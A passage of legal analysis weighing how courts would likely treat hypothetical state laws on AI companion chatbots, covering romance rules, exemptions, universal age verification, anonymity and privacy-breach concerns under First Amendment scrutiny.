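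State B would then need a judge like Clay and evidence like Ohio's. It could reasonably argue that the harm comes from a long, private attachment rather than from any idea. *Garcia* shows why a legislature would worry, but research on companion chatbots is much newer than research on social media. The Virginia judge's order against a one-hour daily limit shows that a rule about time and habits can fail too. A challenge to the whole law would be hard to win under *Moody*, because some of the law's applications are probably valid. Most likely, a court would strike down the romance rule and keep the rest.

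Exemptions could make State B's law harder to defend. California's definition of a companion chatbot leaves out video-game characters that cannot discuss sex or mental health, so the exemption depends on the subject of the conversation. In the Ohio case, an exemption for news sites was one of Clay's two reasons for applying strict scrutiny.

**State C** has passed the law that Thayer recommends. Its law would be the easiest of the three to call content-neutral, because it covers every chatbot and every topic. Thayer thinks it would therefore pass intermediate scrutiny, particularly since Thomas called proof of age a "modest burden", a phrase SCOTUSblog quoted in its report on *Paxton*. But the burden looks modest only in comparison with what the check protects. If a million adults use a chatbot and 2 per cent of them ever ask for sexual material, State A checks 20,000 people, while State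 C checks all million, most of whom wanted help with things like recipes or spreadsheets.

Even intermediate scrutiny forbids a law that burdens substantially more speech than necessary. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and still struck down a ban on registered sex offenders using social media. State C could answer that an age check is not a ban, but it may amount to one for an adult without a current identity document, unless the state accepts other methods. A child who could not pass the check would lose the whole service.

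Thayer also argues that the right to anonymity mostly protects people from retaliation or disgrace among other people, and that nobody fears being judged by a robot. But people do fear leaks, and the IDScan breach gave them reason to. A teenager asking whether his symptoms point to a sexually transmitted disease, or a wife asking how to leave her husband, may not want a licence scan linked to the question.

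State C's law would probably fail in a court that followed the Louisiana and Virginia judges. Its opponents could attack the whole law at once because it burdens every user in the same way. A state would have a better chance in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which the Fifth Circuit covers. If the check came when a user downloaded the app or opened an account, the state's lawyers could argue that the download or sign-up was a commercial transaction and cite the June 4 order.
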